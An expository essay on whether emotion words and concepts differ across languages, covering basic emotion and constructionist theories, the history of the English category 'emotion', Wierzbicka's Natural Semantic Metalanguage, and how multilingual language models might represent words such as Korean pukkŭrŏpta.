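# Emotion concepts across languages and what multilingual language models learn of them

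## Emotion words, emotion concepts and emotions

People all over the world have words for feelings, but these words seldom match one for one across languages. Psychologists, linguists and anthropologists have argued for decades about what this mismatch shows. Some think that only the vocabulary differs. Others think that people in different societies understand emotions differently, or even that the emotions themselves differ. The question now also arises for language models, which are computer programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict and produce more text. A multilingual model learns from text in many languages at once, including emotion words that have no exact equivalents in the other languages.

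The argument can easily go wrong if we confuse emotion words, emotion concepts and emotion episodes. An emotion word is a word that speakers use to name or ascribe an emotion, such as English "anger". An emotion concept is what a person knows about a kind of emotion, including what causes it, how it feels, how it shows and what tends to follow. Learning one takes a good part of childhood. An emotion episode is a particular occurrence of an emotion, such as a tenant's fury at a landlord one morning, and may last only ten minutes.

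Claims about cultural difference come in three strengths. The weakest is that languages divide emotional life differently. A stronger claim is that speakers of those languages have different emotion concepts. The strongest is that they have different emotions, so that a kind of episode familiar in one society is rare or unknown in another.

The Korean adjective *pukkŭrŏpta* shows how much these claims differ. *EVOKE* (Jung, Shin and Bergen, 2026), a dataset of Korean and English emotion words, glosses it as both "shy" and "shameful". A Korean speaker can use it for both a child who hides behind a parent's leg and an adult caught lying, while an English speaker needs a different word for each.

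So the two languages may have the same concepts even though their vocabularies differ. English speakers use "funny" for both "odd" and "humorous" but still distinguish the two. Korean speakers may likewise have two concepts and one word for them, and Jung and colleagues treat *pukkŭrŏpta* as a word with several senses. Korean also has narrower adjectives, *suchupta* for shyness and *suchi'sŭrŏpta* for disgrace, so speakers can mark the difference when they want to. Or perhaps Korean speakers have a single broad concept, something like shrinking from other people's gaze, with shyness as its mild form and shame as its severe form. The dictionary entry would look the same either way, so a researcher would have to find out what Korean speakers know about these states, for instance by asking them to sort stories of shy children and disgraced adults without using any of the words.

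The "funny" example comes from *Do Words for Emotions—Like “Happy” or “Fear”—Mean the Same Thing*, a Behavioral Scientist article by researchers who study colexification, the use of one word form for two or more concepts. They think speakers usually use one word for several concepts because the concepts seem similar to them. If so, a shared word is some evidence that speakers see the concepts as similar, though it is weak in any single case.

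A dictionary match between two emotion words also does little to prove that speakers use them in the same way. *Are Expressions for Music Emotions the Same Across Cultures?* (2025) compared how speakers of Korean, Portuguese and English applied emotion terms to music. On a scale where 1 means identical use, terms with a direct English translation correlated with that translation at only .61 on average for Korean and .59 for Portuguese. The Korean word for "passionate" correlated with the English word at .05. Careless rating cannot fully explain this low correlation, because two halves of the Korean sample agreed at .49 on the Korean word, and two halves of the English-speaking sample agreed at .60 on the English one. Describing a song differs somewhat from ascribing an emotion to a person, so the figures may overstate the mismatch in everyday talk.

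Claims about emotional episodes need a different kind of evidence from claims about concepts. Even if Korean speakers do have the one broad concept, a Korean and a Canadian who each forget a colleague's name in front of a full room might blush, look away and feel heat in the face in the same way, then categorize the event differently. Only measurements of bodies, behaviour and feelings could show whether their reactions are alike.

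In a much-cited case, the anthropologist Robert Levy reported that Tahitians had no word for sadness, yet he saw sad expressions on people who had suffered a loss. Ekman (1993) argues in *Facial Expression and Emotion* that a missing word means only that a language has no single term for the emotion, and that the emotion may still occur. But Levy judged the faces to be sad as an outsider. Ekman notes that Levy never asked Tahitians to pick out the face of someone whose child had died, and that nobody had yet run such a test with speakers of any language said to lack a word for an emotion.

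Researchers sometimes move from claims about emotion words to claims about emotions. The Behavioral Scientist article reports a comparison of word meanings in 2,474 languages and suggests from it that emotions themselves might be less universal than people had thought. It also describes the test that this conclusion would need. In Austronesian languages of the Pacific, words for love tend to be associated with words for pity and grief, so researchers could measure whether Pacific Islanders react to stories about love with more bodily aversion than Americans do.

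### Two theories of what an emotion is

How far emotion concepts and emotional episodes can occur separately depends on what an emotion is, and psychologists disagree about that. Both camps need two terms for the simplest aspects of feeling. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a state is, and arousal is how activated or calm it is. *Core Affect and the Psychological Construction of Emotion* (Russell, 2003) draws them as the axes of a map. The horizontal axis runs from agony through a neutral point to ecstasy, and the vertical axis runs from sleep through drowsiness and alertness to frenetic excitement. Russell calls a person's position on this map core affect. A person always has some core affect, with or without a word for it, much as they always feel some temperature.

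Barrett and Russell (1999), in *The Structure of Current Affect*, held that two dimensions, pleasantness and activation, are enough to describe affect, and noted that the same two appear in the meanings of feeling words across many cultures. But these dimensions are not enough to tell all emotions apart. Fear and anger, for example, are close together on both dimensions because both are unpleasant and activated.

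Basic emotion theory starts from that shortcoming. Ekman (1992), in *An Argument for Basic Emotions*, had once believed that a pleasant–unpleasant scale could capture the differences among emotions, and gave the belief up after finding facial expressions that appeared to be universal. The theory holds that a few emotions are separate kinds, and that each evolved because it helped with a recurring task in life, such as escaping danger or coping with loss. Ekman listed nine marks of a basic emotion:

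- a distinctive universal signal, such as a facial expression
- presence in other primates
- a distinctive physiology
- universal features in the events that set it off
- coherence among the responses
- quick onset
- brief duration
- automatic appraisal, meaning a fast and unreflective evaluation of the situation
- unbidden occurrence

Anger, fear, sadness, enjoyment, disgust and surprise were Ekman's main cases. Contempt, shame, guilt, embarrassment and awe were candidates.

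In this account, each basic emotion is a family of states that share a theme supplied by evolution and vary with learning, temperament and the occasion. Ekman and the psychologist Wallace Friesen described more than 60 expressions of anger, all with lowered brows, raised upper eyelids and tightened lips. English has "annoyance", "rage", "resentment" and "indignation" for states in this family, and another language might have many more such words or hardly any. Ekman saw no reason to expect vocabulary to match the families perfectly. The theory therefore predicts that emotion words in every language will cluster around the same few themes, but that the number of words per theme will vary. This prediction is so loose that *pukkŭrŏpta* could hardly count against it, since shame was only a candidate for the list of basic emotions.

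*Agreement on emotion labels' frequency in eight Spanish linguistic areas* describes a firmer version, the traditional view that universal prototypes of emotion become established in language, so that people of different cultures converge when they label emotions. Some evidence supports this kind of regularity. In *Universal Development of Emotion Categories in Natural Language*, Hupka, Lenton and Hutchison (1999) found that most languages had added emotion categories in a broadly similar order, starting with anger and guilt, followed by adoration, alarm, amusement and depression. This order is unexpected on Ekman's theory, which has firmer evidence for fear than for guilt. The researchers also took the 25 categories they looked for from a study of English synonyms, so they measured the similarity in terms of English categories.

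Constructionism reverses the relation between concept and episode. Russell regards "fear" and "anger" as folk concepts that may or may not pick out anything useful to a science of the mind. His imaginary Alice freezes when she is afraid of falling, squashes a spider she knows is harmless, speeds to the airport for fear of missing a flight, and phones the doctor when she fears her child is ill. These episodes share no obvious feature apart from the label. In Russell's account, an episode combines core affect that a person attributes to some object with ordinary perceiving, thinking and planning, and it counts as fear if the whole fits the prototype of fear well enough.

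The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett gives concepts a larger role, arguing that the experience of emotion results from conceptualising a very basic form of affect. In *The role of language in emotion*, Lindquist, MacCormack and Shablack (2015) describe the process as combining sensations from inside the body, sensations from the outside world, and knowledge of emotion concepts. In a dark alley, a pounding heart becomes fear when knowledge about fear gives it that meaning. They compare the result to table salt, which has properties that neither sodium nor chlorine has alone. Episodes of anger vary so much in how they look and feel that little except the word holds the category together, so Lindquist and colleagues call the word the "glue". The concepts also vary by culture, and *Putting Emotional Memories in Context* lists knowledge of those "most relevant to one's culture" among the ingredients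 of an emotion.

On this view, emotion vocabularies should vary a good deal but share valence and arousal, and children who learn different sets of concepts should come to have somewhat different emotions. Lindquist and colleagues cite evidence that people see posed scowls and wrinkled noses as merely unpleasant when experimenters impair their access to the meanings of words such as "disgust" and "anger". They also cite an experiment in which people who encountered labels for fear before listening to unpleasant music later avoided risks more than people who encountered labels for anger or no emotion labels. These results make it harder to hold that people only use words to describe emotions they already have. However, the experiments do not compare speakers of two languages, and a basic emotion theorist could reply that the labels changed people's judgements but not the underlying emotion.

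If Korean speakers did have one concept where English speakers have two, very little would follow about their emotions on Ekman's theory. Barrett holds that the concept helps to make the episode, so a different concept is a reason to expect different episodes. Russell's position lies between these. He holds that core affect comes and goes whatever concepts a person has, but that the concepts determine which events count as fear or shame and how people perceive their own state.

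Van Heijst, Ploeger and Kret (2025), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, use "emotion" for the body's regulatory response to an event and "feeling" for the mental representation of that response. Basic emotion theory is then mainly about emotion, and Barrett's theory mainly about feeling. On those definitions, Korean and English speakers could have the same emotions but different feelings. Barrett, Atzil, Bliss-Moreau and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Constructed Emotion*, reject this compromise, calling the two theories "intrinsically irreconcilable", with incommensurate assumptions and different methods of evaluation. If they are right, no single experiment on *pukkŭrŏpta* is likely to satisfy supporters of both theories.

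### Russell's 1991 review

James Russell reviewed the cross-cultural evidence in *Culture and the Categorization of Emotions* (1991). The review covered ethnographic and comparative studies of emotion vocabularies, the emotions people infer from faces, and the dimensions that underlie people's judgements of how similar emotions are. The vocabularies ranged from more than 2,000 words in English to fewer than ten among the Chewong of Malaysia. Russell concluded that people of different languages and cultures categorise emotions in partly similar and partly different ways.

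The five hypotheses that Russell considered are more useful than that verdict, because most of them leave room for both findings. Broad categories might be universal while their subdivisions are local. The clearest examples of each category might be universal while its boundaries are local. Emotion categories might all have developed from a single primitive category of bodily arousal. Most categories might be local but definable using simpler meanings that all languages share. Or each category might be a script, an expected sequence of causes, feelings and actions, with some universal steps and some local ones. The hypothesis about boundaries fits *pukkŭrŏpta* fairly well, since Korean and English speakers could agree on the clearest examples of shame but differ on how far the category extends towards shyness.

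Russell later drew on the review for two claims about words: that some languages have no word for "emotion", and that some lack exact equivalents of "fear" and "anger".

### Comparing meanings as numbers

A language model that learns from text meets emotions through words, and the nearest thing it has to an emotion concept is a pattern of numbers. It represents each word, or piece of a word, as an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Words that occur in similar contexts tend to end up with similar lists. To measure the similarity, researchers treat two lists as arrows from the same point and take the cosine of the angle between them:

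cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the length of the arrow, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A cosine of 1 means the arrows point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

Take some invented embeddings of only two numbers each. In an English model "shy" is (1, 0), "ashamed" is (3, 4) and "angry" is (0, 1). The cosine of "shy" and "ashamed" is (1×3 + 0×4) / (1×5) = 0.6. In a separate Korean model *suchupta* is (0, 1), *pukkŭrŏpta* is (−3, 4) and *hwanada*, "to be angry", is (−1, 0). The similarity tables are these:

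| English | shy | ashamed | angry |
|---|---|---|---|
| shy | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| ashamed | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| angry | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

| Korean | *suchupta* | *pukkŭrŏpta* | *hwanada* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *suchupta* | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| *pukkŭrŏpta* | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 |
| *hwanada* | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |

The cosine of "shy" and *suchupta* is 0, although they mean nearly the same thing. This figure is meaningless because the two models' axes are unrelated. Representational similarity analysis compares the tables instead. Each table has three distinct entries above its diagonal: 0.6, 0 and 0.8 for English, and 0.8, 0 and 0.6 for Korean. The correlation between these two rows is about 0.88. It is below 1 because "ashamed" is closer to "angry" than to "shy", while *pukkŭrŏpta* is closer to *suchupta*. A real study would need far more than three pairs; twenty words would give 190 pairs. Researchers can also compare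 a model with a human group by applying the same procedure to people's ratings of how similar emotions are.

Before the correlation can be calculated, somebody has to pair *pukkŭrŏpta* with "ashamed", and choosing *suchi'sŭrŏpta* instead might well change the result. The method takes translation equivalents as given, and the music study shows how unreliable they can be.

In a multilingual model, the words of all the languages share one space from the start. Its builders split the training text into tokens, which are words or word fragments from one vocabulary shared by all the languages. Each token has an embedding, and the same network processes every language. As the model learns to predict tokens in Korean, English and other languages, its errors lead to changes in both the embeddings and the network. Even without a dictionary, similar contexts, names and numerals common to many languages,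 and passages that mix or translate languages can all draw translation equivalents together. A word like *pukkŭrŏpta* may take up several tokens, and the later layers adjust its representation to fit the surrounding sentence. Researchers therefore often average over tokens or over many sentences so that they can compare "ashamed" with *pukkŭrŏpta* directly.

When a model has learned *pukkŭrŏpta* from Korean text and "ashamed" from English text, does it keep each language's distinctions or fit one language's words to the other's concepts? If emotions are built from learned concepts, as constructionists hold, which culture's concepts would the model's emotions be built from, if it has any?

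## The English category "emotion" and its history

When psychologists ask whether emotions are universal, they use a category that English-speaking theorists adopted only about two hundred years ago. Earlier writers had long discussed fear, anger and joy, but sorted them under several headings, chiefly passions, affections, appetites and sentiments. The historian Thomas Dixon traced the change in *From Passions to Emotions* (2003) and the article *Emotion* (2012). If the category is a recent product of one language, it may be a poor tool for comparing the emotional lives of people who speak other languages.

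### From passions and affections to emotions

The older scheme grew out of a dispute between Christian theologians and the Stoic philosophers of Greece and Rome. The Stoics regarded passions as diseases of the soul. A wise person who felt the first stirring of fear would stay calm by withholding assent from the judgement behind it, such as the judgement that exile would be a disaster. Augustine agreed that passions could lead people into sin, but thought that someone who no longer trembled or grieved would have lost their humanity without finding peace. Christians therefore needed separate terms for feelings to resist and feelings to cultivate. Thomas Aquinas assigned these feelings to different parts of the soul. Passions were movements of the sense appetite, while affections were movements of the intellectual appetite, or will. An affection could be warm and still be rational and voluntary.

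Everyday usage was looser, and some writers called almost any strong feeling a passion. But the division lasted into the early nineteenth century, when the physician Thomas Cogan reported that people tended to use "passion" for evil propensities and "affection" for virtuous ones, such as a parent's love.

"Emotion" came into English from French early in the seventeenth century. John Florio used it in a translation of Montaigne and apologised to readers for this and other "uncouth termes". At first "emotion" meant physical agitation, and people applied it to crowds, trees and the weather. In the eighteenth century, writers increasingly used it for the bodily stirrings that accompany a feeling, and then for feelings themselves. David Hume and Adam Smith used it for feelings, though often just to avoid repeating "passion".

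Thomas Brown, professor of moral philosophy at Edinburgh, made "emotion" a theoretical term. In lectures between 1810 and 1820, he put the appetites, passions and affections into a single class of "emotions". He told students that the word was hard to define, and suggested "vivid feelings" that arise when a person considers something perceived, remembered or imagined. This separated emotions from thought and from sensations, which outside objects cause directly. Feelings that Aquinas had assigned to the intellectual part of the soul now belonged to a class that excluded thinking.

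Charles Bell, another Edinburgh physician, gave the body a larger role. He held that movements of the heart and lungs come before the mental emotion and strengthen it, and that all people have the same emotions because their organs work in the same way. When William James asked "What is an emotion?" in 1884 and answered that it was the feeling of changes in one's own body, the category was only a couple of generations old. Dixon thinks theorists had still not settled whether emotions were mainly mental or mainly bodily.

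Dixon attributes the success of the new word partly to the secularisation of psychology. Writers used "passions" and "affections" alongside "soul", "sin" and "grace", but they used "emotion", which appeared in no English translation of the Bible, alongside "organism" and "nerves". Charles Darwin and other scientific writers adopted it readily, while Christian writers at Oxford and Cambridge kept the older terms. But Dixon acknowledges that Brown and Bell both wrote as believers in a God, so secularisation seems to explain the spread of the category better than its invention.

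The new category was very broad. One early book used "emotion" for "feelings, states of feeling, pleasures, pains, passions, sentiments, affections", and a later writer listed more than a hundred states. Psychologists still complain about this breadth. In a 2010 survey by Carroll Izard, leading emotion scientists moderately supported the statement that the term is ambiguous and "has no status in science".

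Dixon concludes that such a haphazard history does not strongly suggest that "emotion" names a natural kind, a grouping that exists in nature whether or not anyone has a word for it. Gold is the usual example, because what chemists discover about one sample holds for the rest. Dixon calls the history "relevant if not decisive", which seems right. It is also more relevant to the general term than to the particular states the term covers. Theorists had discussed hope, fear, love and anger together for centuries before Brown, but they grouped them differently.

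### Acedia, and what historians make of such cases

An emotion concept can also fall out of use. Fourth-century Christian monks in the Egyptian desert used the Greek word *akēdia* (Latin *acedia*) for an affliction they expected around midday. Evagrius of Pontus, who lived among them, wrote that the sun seems hardly to move for the afflicted monk, who keeps looking outside to see how long it is until the meal. The monk begins to hate the place and the work, suspects that the other monks no longer care for him, remembers his family and longs to leave. Evagrius blamed a demon and advised the monk to stay in his cell. John Cassian brought the idea to Latin monasteries, and later preachers applied it to lay people who neglected their religious duties. The English form, "accidie", eventually gave way to "sloth", which now suggests little more than laziness.

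Dictionaries still list "accidie", but English speakers have largely stopped treating its parts as one concept. The concept combined a cause (a demon), a feeling (listless and restless at once), a typical act (leaving the cell) and a judgment (sin). English speakers today would divide such cases among boredom, depression and burnout, none of which involves a demon or a failure towards God. In *Cross-Cultural Calibration of Words and Emotions*, Parkinson accordingly counts "accidie" among the words with no direct translation into contemporary English.

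It is much harder to say whether people have also stopped having the episodes. Someone who works alone at home, checks the clock every ten minutes and dreams of quitting may feel much as the monk did. Ekman could say that this is the same state and only the name has gone out of use. Barrett could say that it is a different state without the monk's beliefs about demons and sin. The texts fit both accounts, and nobody can measure the monk's feelings to decide between them.

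Conversely, Ponsonnet points out in *Aboriginal Languages, and the Linguistic Representation of Emotions* that a language may keep words for emotions that no longer matter much to its speakers, because they inherit much of their vocabulary. People also coin new emotion words. *Imagining Neo-Emotions* (2025) considers whether historians can use "neo-emotions", invented terms for experiences that are either new or previously unnamed. Deciding whether a given coinage names a new experience or an old one is the reverse of the problem with acedia.

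Historians have been writing about past emotions for about a century; *History in British Tears* (Dixon, 2012) opens with Johan Huizinga, Norbert Elias and Lucien Febvre. The medievalist Barbara Rosenwein objected to the story, encouraged by such early works, that medieval people vented their feelings like children and modern people learned restraint. Rosenwein proposed that historians instead study "emotional communities", groups such as a monastery, a court or a family whose members value the same emotions and share norms for expressing them. These communities can coexist, and a person can belong to several. To study a community, Rosenwein collected its writings, listed the emotion words in them, and examined who used each word and whether they used it with approval or blame. On this approach, acedia was at first a concept used by monks, and a claim about "the medieval concept" of it would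 be too broad. Claims about "the Korean concept" or "the English concept" of shame may be too broad for the same reason. However, the method reveals more about norms than about feelings, and mostly about the norms of people who could write.

In *The Navigation of Feeling* (2001), William Reddy, a historian of France, called a statement such as "I am angry with you" an "emotive". It resembles a description, since it can be wrong, but making it also changes the speaker. Someone who says "I love you" may feel the love grow stronger, or may realise that it has gone. A society that demands some emotives and punishes others will therefore affect what its members feel. Reddy argued that this happened in France around the Revolution, when sentimental sincerity became a political duty. But he also thought that feelings could resist the words, and that people suffered when they did. If so, a culture's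 concepts influence emotion episodes without wholly making them. Parkinson adds that such statements affect the listener. For example, telling people that you are angry with them may lead them to apologise.

### Languages reported to have no word for "emotion"

The usual list of languages without a general word for emotion goes back to Russell's 1991 review, which drew on ethnographers' reports about Tahitian, Ifaluk, Chewong and Samoan, among others. Such reports can mean either that a language has no word that groups feelings together, or that it has a general word that covers a different range of states than "emotion" does.

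Santos (2015), in *Emotions*, summarises the linguist Anna Wierzbicka's view that "emotion" is a word specific to English culture, with no counterpart in German or Russian. German *Emotion* and Russian *emotsiya* are borrowings. The older everyday words, *Gefühl* and *chuvstvo*, are closer to "feeling" and also cover bodily sensations. English has "feeling" too, but in *Introduction* (1999), the opening chapter of *Emotions across Languages and Cultures*, Wierzbicka suggests that many psychologists prefer "emotion" because it sounds more objective.

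Dalabon, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia, looks like a better candidate. In *Emotion nouns in Australian languages*, Ponsonnet (2016) finds only two emotion nouns proper in Dalabon, compared with about 315 in French. But one of them, *yolh-no*, means roughly "pep, feelings", which is fairly general. The count also leaves out whatever speakers express with verbs and adjectives.

It is well established that many languages have no exact equivalent of "emotion". English had none before Brown's lectures, yet philosophers and preachers of the time wrote about the passions at great length. The lack of an equivalent is therefore weak evidence that a language's speakers have no general way to talk about feelings. Wierzbicka does not draw that conclusion either. According to NSM Approach's *Browsing results for Emotions*, her working hypotheses include that every language has a word for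 "feel" and words that overlap in meaning with "angry", "afraid" and "ashamed".

### The argument from Anglocentrism

Wierzbicka's complaint extends from "emotion" to the names of particular emotions. Wierzbicka (1992), in *Talking about emotions*, called happiness, fear and anger cultural artifacts of English, just as *liget* is an artifact of Ilongot, a language of the Philippines. On this view it is as inappropriate to describe human emotions in general in terms of "anger" as in terms of *liget*. The argument runs roughly like this:

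1. Psychologists took categories such as anger and disgust from English words.
2. Those words have a local history, and many languages have no exact counterparts for them.
3. If many languages do not draw a distinction, that is a reason to doubt that it marks a scientific kind.
4. So psychologists need evidence for these categories that does not depend on English vocabulary.

The categories came from English. In one influential study, which Parkinson describes, Shaver and colleagues (1987) collected 213 words and asked 112 American psychology students how well each one exemplified "emotion". They kept 135 words, and another 100 students sorted these into piles by meaning. Six groups emerged: affection, happiness, depression, anger, fear and amazement. The amazement group had only three words and may have been an artifact, as the researchers had kept "surprise" in the list because earlier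 theorists considered it a basic emotion.

The category's English origin is not a defect, however, if researchers revise it. Chemists started with the everyday word "salt" and gave it a technical definition quite different from its ordinary meaning. Scarantino, in *How to Define Emotions Scientifically*, argues that psychologists can keep studying separate emotions as long as they transform the traditional categories. Griffiths, in *Is Emotion a Natural Kind*, considers the objection that emotion words serve largely to judge whether people feel as they should, and replies that empirical discoveries can still affect the concepts.

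Scarantino and Griffiths (2011) argue in *Don't Give Up on Basic Emotions* that "anger" and "fear" are basic as concepts, but that only some forms of anger and fear are biologically basic emotions. For example, a flash of rage when a stranger grabs your arm might be biologically basic, but a year of resentment about a tax might not be. This possible revision defends the science of basic emotions but gives up English "anger" as one of its categories, which is much of what Wierzbicka asked for.

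English emotion words do also have a local history. "Anger" comes from an Old Norse word for grief or trouble, and "disgust" entered English only around 1600. But requiring exact counterparts in other languages is too strict, because few words of any kind have them. A better test is how far the meanings overlap. The music study suggests that the overlap can be poor, but Wierzbicka's own hypothesis about "angry" and "afraid" implies some overlap in every language.

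The weakest step in the argument is doubting that a category is real because some languages don't distinguish it. English had no word "mammal" until the nineteenth century, but whales and bats were already mammals. Steven Pinker reasoned similarly about thought, holding that the concepts behind English words are "thinkable even if they are nameless" in other cultures. In *Emotional universals* (1999), Wierzbicka calls this "naive and ethnocentric" because it treats the distinctions of one's native language as features of the human mind. Pinker's claim does need evidence from each culture. But biologists could defend "mammal" by pointing to milk, hair and common descent, whatever words people used. The absence of a word therefore removes one possible reason to believe a category is real, that unrelated peoples had all noticed it, but doesn't affect the other reasons.

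That is enough to support the conclusion, which is only that independent evidence is needed. Barrett argued in *Are Emotions Natural Kinds?* (2006) that the evidence did not fit emotions with "boundaries that are carved in nature", and proposed that researchers focus on core affect instead. Scarantino replied in *Core Affect and Natural Affective Kinds* that core affect has the same problem, and that researchers would have to split both core affect and the everyday emotion categories into more uniform groups.

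Those on the other side can cite brain studies reviewed in *The Universality of Emotion* (Irish, 2025), in which researchers told six basic emotions apart by patterns of activity spread across the brain, even across different people. This is the right sort of evidence because it does not depend on what people call their feelings. However, the researchers chose the six categories beforehand. If a program can sort brain scans into six groups, the groups must differ in some way, but another set of categories might do as well or better. Irish also reports a survey in which 88 percent of emotion researchers saw compelling evidence for universals in "any aspect of emotion". Barrett could agree with that, since valence and arousal are aspects of emotion, so the result is little evidence that anger or disgust is universal.

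Griffiths is more radical about "emotion" itself. *Emotions as Natural and Normative Kinds* argues that the states English speakers call emotions are unlikely to be similar enough for a single scientific psychology to cover them. Griffiths has compared the category with the "superlunary" objects of ancient astronomy, everything beyond the moon's orbit, which exist but do not form a class that astronomers can usefully study as one. The blog post *Emotions and Natural Kinds* stresses that, for Griffiths, emotions may have something in common, but not the kinds of properties that scientific psychology investigates. Griffiths would divide them into "affect programs", which are primitive and automatic, and "higher cognitive emotions". Dixon notes that this division resembles the old distinction between passions and affections, and suggests that psychologists revive some version of it. That would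 at least prevent sweeping claims about all emotions, but the old distinction also has a local history, in Latin theology.

Under both Scarantino's proposal and Griffiths's, researchers can correct the boundaries of "anger" once they are studying it, but they may never test a grouping that English does not suggest to them. One remedy is to start from other languages' vocabularies. Shaver and colleagues later repeated their sorting study with Indonesian words and found similar groups, which is some evidence that the first result was not peculiar to English. The Korean words in Jung and colleagues' 2026 dataset could serve the same purpose. However, words from any language provide only candidate categories. Parkinson notes that "terror" may differ from "fear" only in intensity, so a separate word need not mean a separate emotion. This applies to *liget* as much as to "anger".

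## Describing emotions in words every language has

Anna Wierzbicka proposes to solve the problem of English categories by defining emotion words, including English ones, in a vocabulary that favours no language. She and the linguist Cliff Goddard call it the Natural Semantic Metalanguage (NSM). It consists of very simple meanings, such as "good", "want" and "feel", which they believe speakers of every language can express. If they are right, an analyst could define *pukkŭrŏpta* using only these meanings, and a translator could put the definition into English or Polish without changing its meaning.

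### Semantic primes

Wierzbicka and Goddard call the simple meanings semantic primes. Leibniz had imagined an "alphabet of human thoughts", a stock of concepts too simple to define, and Wierzbicka set out to find it by comparing languages. Her first list, in 1972, had 14 primes. Wierzbicka (2021) recounts in *“Semantic Primitives”, fifty years later* that the list grew to 61 by 2006 and 65 by 2014, and has stayed at 65 since, though one prime has changed form.

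Emotion words need only part of the list. Goddard and Ye (2014), in *Exploring “happiness” and “pain” across languages and cultures*, put it at between a third and a half. The main ones are:

- "someone", "I" and "people"
- "feel", "think", "know", "want" and "don't want"
- "good", "bad" and "very"
- "do" and "happen"
- "now", "moment" and other primes of time
- "because", "can", "not" and "like" (in the sense of similarity)
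- "body" and "part", mostly for sensations such as pain

A meaning counts as a prime only if it cannot be defined in simpler terms. Attempts to define "good", for example, soon rely on words like "desirable" or "valuable", which are harder to understand than "good" itself. Every language must also have a way to express the prime, whether a word, a part of a word or a fixed phrase. A language may have two forms for one prime, as English has "other" and "else". One form may also express two primes, as long as they occur in different constructions.

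A definition may use only primes, combined in ways that all languages allow. It can say that someone "feels something good", feels it towards another person, or feels something bad in a part of the body. It can also say that someone "thinks like this", followed by the thought as a direct quotation. But it cannot say "I think that she's at home", because many languages do not use their word for "think" this way. In practice, analysts sometimes add a few words that are not primes, such as "round" in a definition of "head", to keep the definition short.

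Linguists gather evidence for the primes one language at a time. NSM Approach, the project's website, has tables of primes for 27 languages, including Korean and Polish, and 150 sentences that a fieldworker can ask speakers to translate. Supporters report finding the primes in more than 90 of the world's six or seven thousand languages.

### "Happy" and *szczęśliwy*

The usual Polish translation of "happy" is *szczęśliwy*. Goddard and Ye paraphrase the English adjective, as in "He was happy", roughly like this:

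1. This person "thought like this for some time":
2. "many good things are happening to me now as I want";
3. and I can do many things as I want;
4. and this is good.
5. Because of this, the person felt something good,
6. much as people often feel when they think this way.

The English word "happy" now describes a fairly mild state. Before the eighteenth century it meant something rarer and more intense, close to good fortune, as German *glücklich* and French *heureux* still do.

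The Slavic words seem to have stayed closer to that older sense. The Russian noun *sčast'e*, related to Polish *szczęście* ("happiness"), is the best example. In *What's wrong with «happiness studies»?*, Wierzbicka paraphrases both it and its English counterpart. She distinguishes happiness as a lasting state from happiness as a feeling, and the table compares the two words as names for the feeling, as in "a moment of happiness".

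| | "happiness" | *sčast'e* |
|---|---|---|
| Event | none required | something happens, and the person thinks something because of it |
| Feeling | "something good" | "something very good", of a kind people seldom feel |
| Thought about what is happening | something good is happening to me "as I want" | something very good is happening, and such things are rare |
| Thought about wanting | "I can do something now as I want" | "I can't want anything more now" |
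| Thought about expectations | none | I did not expect this to happen to me now |
| Judgement | this is good | this is very good, and so is being able to think and feel this way |

The two paraphrases differ from the first line onward. An English speaker can feel a moment of happiness when nothing in particular has happened, but *sčast'e* always comes from some event. Almost every later line is stronger in the Russian paraphrase. For example, the Russian speaker wants nothing more, while the English speaker has what they want but could want more.

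Wierzbicka supports these lines with phrases in which the Russian word appears. Russians speak of a heart "filled" with *sčast'e*, which fits having nothing more to want, and of "sharp" or "piercing" *sčast'e*, which suggests that it comes suddenly. She also cites a sentence about an Englishman who experiences *sčast'e* when he settles by the fire with a good brandy after a hunt. Many Russians find the sentence funny because the word is far too grand for the occasion.

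The Polish word *szczęśliwy* probably differs from "happy" in the same main ways as its Russian counterpart. Wierzbicka holds that the counterparts of "happiness" in most European languages did not weaken as the English word did. But the evidence for the line about surprise comes from Russian phrases, and an analyst would have to find similar Polish ones before including that line in a paraphrase of *szczęśliwy*.

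The mismatch matters for surveys that rank nations by happiness. If *szczęśliwy* has a stricter meaning than "happy", a Pole and an American who feel equally good could give different answers. Some surveys avoid the word by asking Poles whether they are *zadowolony* ("satisfied") with their work or family, while asking English speakers whether they are "happy with" them. Maps of the happiest nations still use these results.

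### The template and the proposed universals

The paraphrase of "happy" follows a template that fits many English emotion words. A person has a thought, which the paraphrase spells out, and because of it feels something good or bad, like what people feel when they think such things. Emotions therefore differ mostly in the thought. In *Emotions Across Languages and Cultures*, Wierzbicka groups emotion concepts by thoughts such as "something bad happened" and "bad things can happen". Sadness belongs to the first group and fear to the second.

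The same approach lets Wierzbicka state universals without assuming that every language has a word for "fear" or "anger". In her 1999 article on emotional universals, she suggests that speakers of every language can call some feelings good and others bad, and that they have words comparable to "cry" and "smile", interjections that express feelings, and ways to describe a feeling by what happens in the body. Across languages, words that overlap with "afraid" share only the thought that something bad can happen to me, those that overlap with "angry" share only the thought that I want to do something, and those that overlap with "ashamed" share only the thought that people can think something bad about me. In *Comparing emotional norms across languages and cultures* (Wierzbicka, 2009), she calls the human emotional endowment "largely innate and universal", though culture shapes what people do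 with it.

The thought behind "ashamed" could help show whether *pukkŭrŏpta* has one sense or two. The shy child and the adult caught lying may both think that people can think something bad about them. If Korean speakers accepted one paraphrase based on this thought for both cases, that would be some evidence of a single broad concept. If the liar's case needed another line, such as "I did something bad", and speakers rejected that line for the child, two senses would be more likely.

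### Objections and replies

All of this depends on "feel", "think", "good" and "bad" meaning the same thing in every language. The linguist George van Driem denied that Nepali has a word for "feel", and Goddard published a reply. Lillian Brise raised doubts about "feel" in Igala, a Nigerian language, and Wierzbicka acknowledged in 2021 that no one had yet published a full answer to them. Nicholas Evans reports that speakers of Dalabon use a single word, *bengkan*, for both "know" and "think". Wierzbicka and Goddard believe they have refuted this.

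When a word seems too broad to match a prime, NSM researchers generally reply that the word has several meanings. In many languages the word for "feel" also means "taste" or "smell", and Griffith University's *Chart of NSM Semantic Primes* (2017) notes that "feel" and "hear" sometimes share a word. The reply is reasonable, since English "funny" also has two meanings. But it makes the theory hard to refute, because an analyst can always say that the prime is one of the word's meanings. The reply is convincing only if the analyst can point to constructions in which the word has the required meaning and no other.

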